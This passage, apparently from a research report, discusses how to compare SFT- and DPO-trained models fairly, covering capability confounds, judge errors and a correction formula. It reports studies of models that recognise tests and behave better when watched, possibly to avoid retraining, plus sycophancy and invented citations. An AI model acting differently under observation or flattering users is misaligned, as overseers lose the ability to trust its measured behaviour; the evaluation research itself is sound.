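Pilot runs of the SFT and DPO comparison would be a better guide to which behaviours to include than how widely each behaviour varied across these 24 models. The models differ in size, base model and developer, and Petrova and Burden did not compare training methods. A single factor explained 60% of the variation across behaviours and had a correlation of 0.72 with a general index of capability. A test may therefore separate commercial models largely because some are more capable, and be much worse at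 separating two models that share a base and a chat score.

In many of the scenarios, the user applies more pressure only if the model has already shown some weakness. This saves time, but two models can end up facing different conversations, so a fixed script is safer for a controlled comparison.

Researchers can also search for prompts on which models disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants to tell a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. A judge scored twelve models' answers from 0 to 6 on how strongly they favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models disagreed substantially on more than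 70,000.

Models from the same developer also disagreed often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini differed strongly on about 22,000 requests, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. A long list of disagreements is therefore not evidence of different training methods. Some disagreements are also due to chance. If a model has a 30% chance of flattering the user on each prompt, and two identical copies each answer once, one will flatter and the other won't on about 42% of prompts.

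In the SFT and DPO experiment, the researchers could search for prompts on which the runs within each group agree but the two groups differ. They would then have to test those prompts on new runs, because the search would also pick out prompts on which the groups differ by chance. A difference that appeared again in the new runs would apply to prompts of that kind, and its size would not show how often the two groups differ in ordinary use.

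### Separating rival explanations

A difference in behaviour may have several causes. A model that agrees with a false claim may not know the truth, or it may know and agree anyway. Pandey tested this by silencing a small group of components in Gemma. The sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So the model's agreement with users did not depend only on what it knew. Behavioural tests such as MASK approach the same question by comparing neutral answers with answers given under pressure.

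Naboulsi tried to separate two explanations of invented citations by asking models for well-known works, obscure but real works, and works that do not exist. If models invent citations only because they can't recall the real ones, they should do so about equally for obscure and non-existent works. Naboulsi argues that if training has rewarded them for appearing well sourced, these two cases should differ, because the honest answer is different in each.

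The argument is weak because a model that has never learned of an obscure work can't distinguish it from one that doesn't exist, so it may treat the two alike whatever its training rewarded. The prompt experiment was clearer. Asking post-trained models for citations increased fabrication more than asking them for an answer of similar length did, so longer answers don't fully explain the effect. Naboulsi acknowledges that the models may have been following the instruction to cite something, and that only an experiment that changes the reward could settle the matter. The four-version design could do this if one set of raters preferred answers with more citations and another checked whether the cited works existed.

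Explanations that appeal to a model's motives are even harder to separate. If a model behaves better when told that its answers will affect its training, it may be trying to avoid retraining, or it may be producing what a safety researcher seems to expect. A tester could separately vary the stated consequences and the signs of what a researcher expects, to find out which changes the behaviour.

### Models that recognise the test

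Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. At an AUC of 0.89, Santos-Grueiro's bound allows behaviour to differ by more than 50 percentage points between tests and real use, so it offers little reassurance.

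This matters for a comparison of training methods because training affects how well models recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models and found that training a base model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17. Later training stages can affect how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) discuss two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The later version made such remarks roughly twice as often. They write that SFT also increases these remarks, because some of its example texts contain them.

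Models that differ only in how often they recognise tests can appear to differ in values. Suppose an SFT model and a DPO model both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 2% when they do. If the SFT model recognises 20% of the tests and the DPO model 60%, their measured rates are 8.4% and 5.2%. The DPO model seems better behaved, although the two would misbehave equally often in real use.

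A model's own writing style may affect whether it recognises a test. Li and colleagues found that every model rated transcripts of real use as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers. Which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in scores, mostly because of style. In a long conversation a model rereads its own earlier answers, so two models with different styles might not be equally likely to recognise the same test.

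It is less certain whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying the prompt was a test greatly reduced measured bias in almost all the models that received it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an experiment in which Anthropic damped internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on the benchmark answers of open reasoning models.

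Nayan and colleagues found that their models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. This effect is hard to interpret because the models may just have become more cautious after any serious-sounding remark, rather than behaving better for the grader's benefit.

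A tester can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a particular kind of annotation to code more often in tests than in normal use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its annotation rates in tests and normal use still differed by 7.0 points. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points. The researchers deliberately trained both models to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often such differences occur naturally.

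In the SFT and DPO experiment, the researchers could give every model each prompt in two forms, one styled as a benchmark question and the other as an ordinary user's message. If the difference between the methods is about the same size in both, test recognition is a less likely explanation. They could also ask each model to classify the transcripts of its own tests, and report the result next to its score. They would need to control for format, because some models that seem to recognise tests only recognise their layout. In Nayan and colleagues' study, one Gemma model's AUC for recognising tests fell from 0.676 to 0.508 once benchmark-style layout no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test.

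### Errors by the judge

Even with perfect tests, the judge can make two models with the same error rate look different. Suppose the SFT and DPO models both give wrong answers 10% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the SFT model's errors but only 60% of the DPO model's, because the DPO model writes more confidently. The judge also wrongly rejects 2% of each model's correct answers. The measured error rates are then 10.8% for the SFT model and 7.8% for the DPO model. With 1,140 answers per model, this false difference would be statistically significant about 70% of the time, and collecting more answers would make it look more convincing.

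Errors that affect both models equally only make a real difference harder to detect, as with the false alarms in the Gemini comparison. If the true failure rates were 2% and 4%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers would flag about 3.8% and 5.5% of answers. Detecting the difference would then take about 2,240 answers per model instead of 1,140.

Such errors are common enough to matter. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that LLM judges were more lenient towards some languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than towards English. GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate for answers to a set of safety questions differed by up to 19.6 percentage points between languages. When Zhang and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules, each pair agreed only about 70% of the time. Simpler scoring methods can be even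 worse. Using an LLM judge, Nayan and colleagues found that 21 of 140 effects of wording were significant, but they found only one significant effect when they scored the same kind of answers by keywords.

Matching people's overall scores is not enough to show that a judge is reliable. Petrova and Burden's judge had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 50 conversations, but the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same failures (their agreement score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). A judge whose scores match people's for different reasons may score answers wrongly when a new training method changes their style.

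A judge can also change during an experiment. Naboulsi's judge searched the web to check whether cited works existed, but its searches became less reliable during data collection, so it sometimes counted real works as invented. Naboulsi therefore tested whether this had affected some experimental conditions more than others. In the SFT and DPO experiment, the judge should grade answers from all the models in random order, so that any such change affects them equally.

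The best protection is to have people grade a random sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and to estimate the judge's errors separately for each. The corrected failure rate is

(measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example with the confident DPO model, this gives (0.108 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 10% for SFT and (0.078 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 10% for DPO, so the false difference disappears. The final confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the estimates of the judge's errors. The graders also need enough time and knowledge to find errors in the answers, since Wen and colleagues' raters often approved wrong answers that they had only a few minutes to check.
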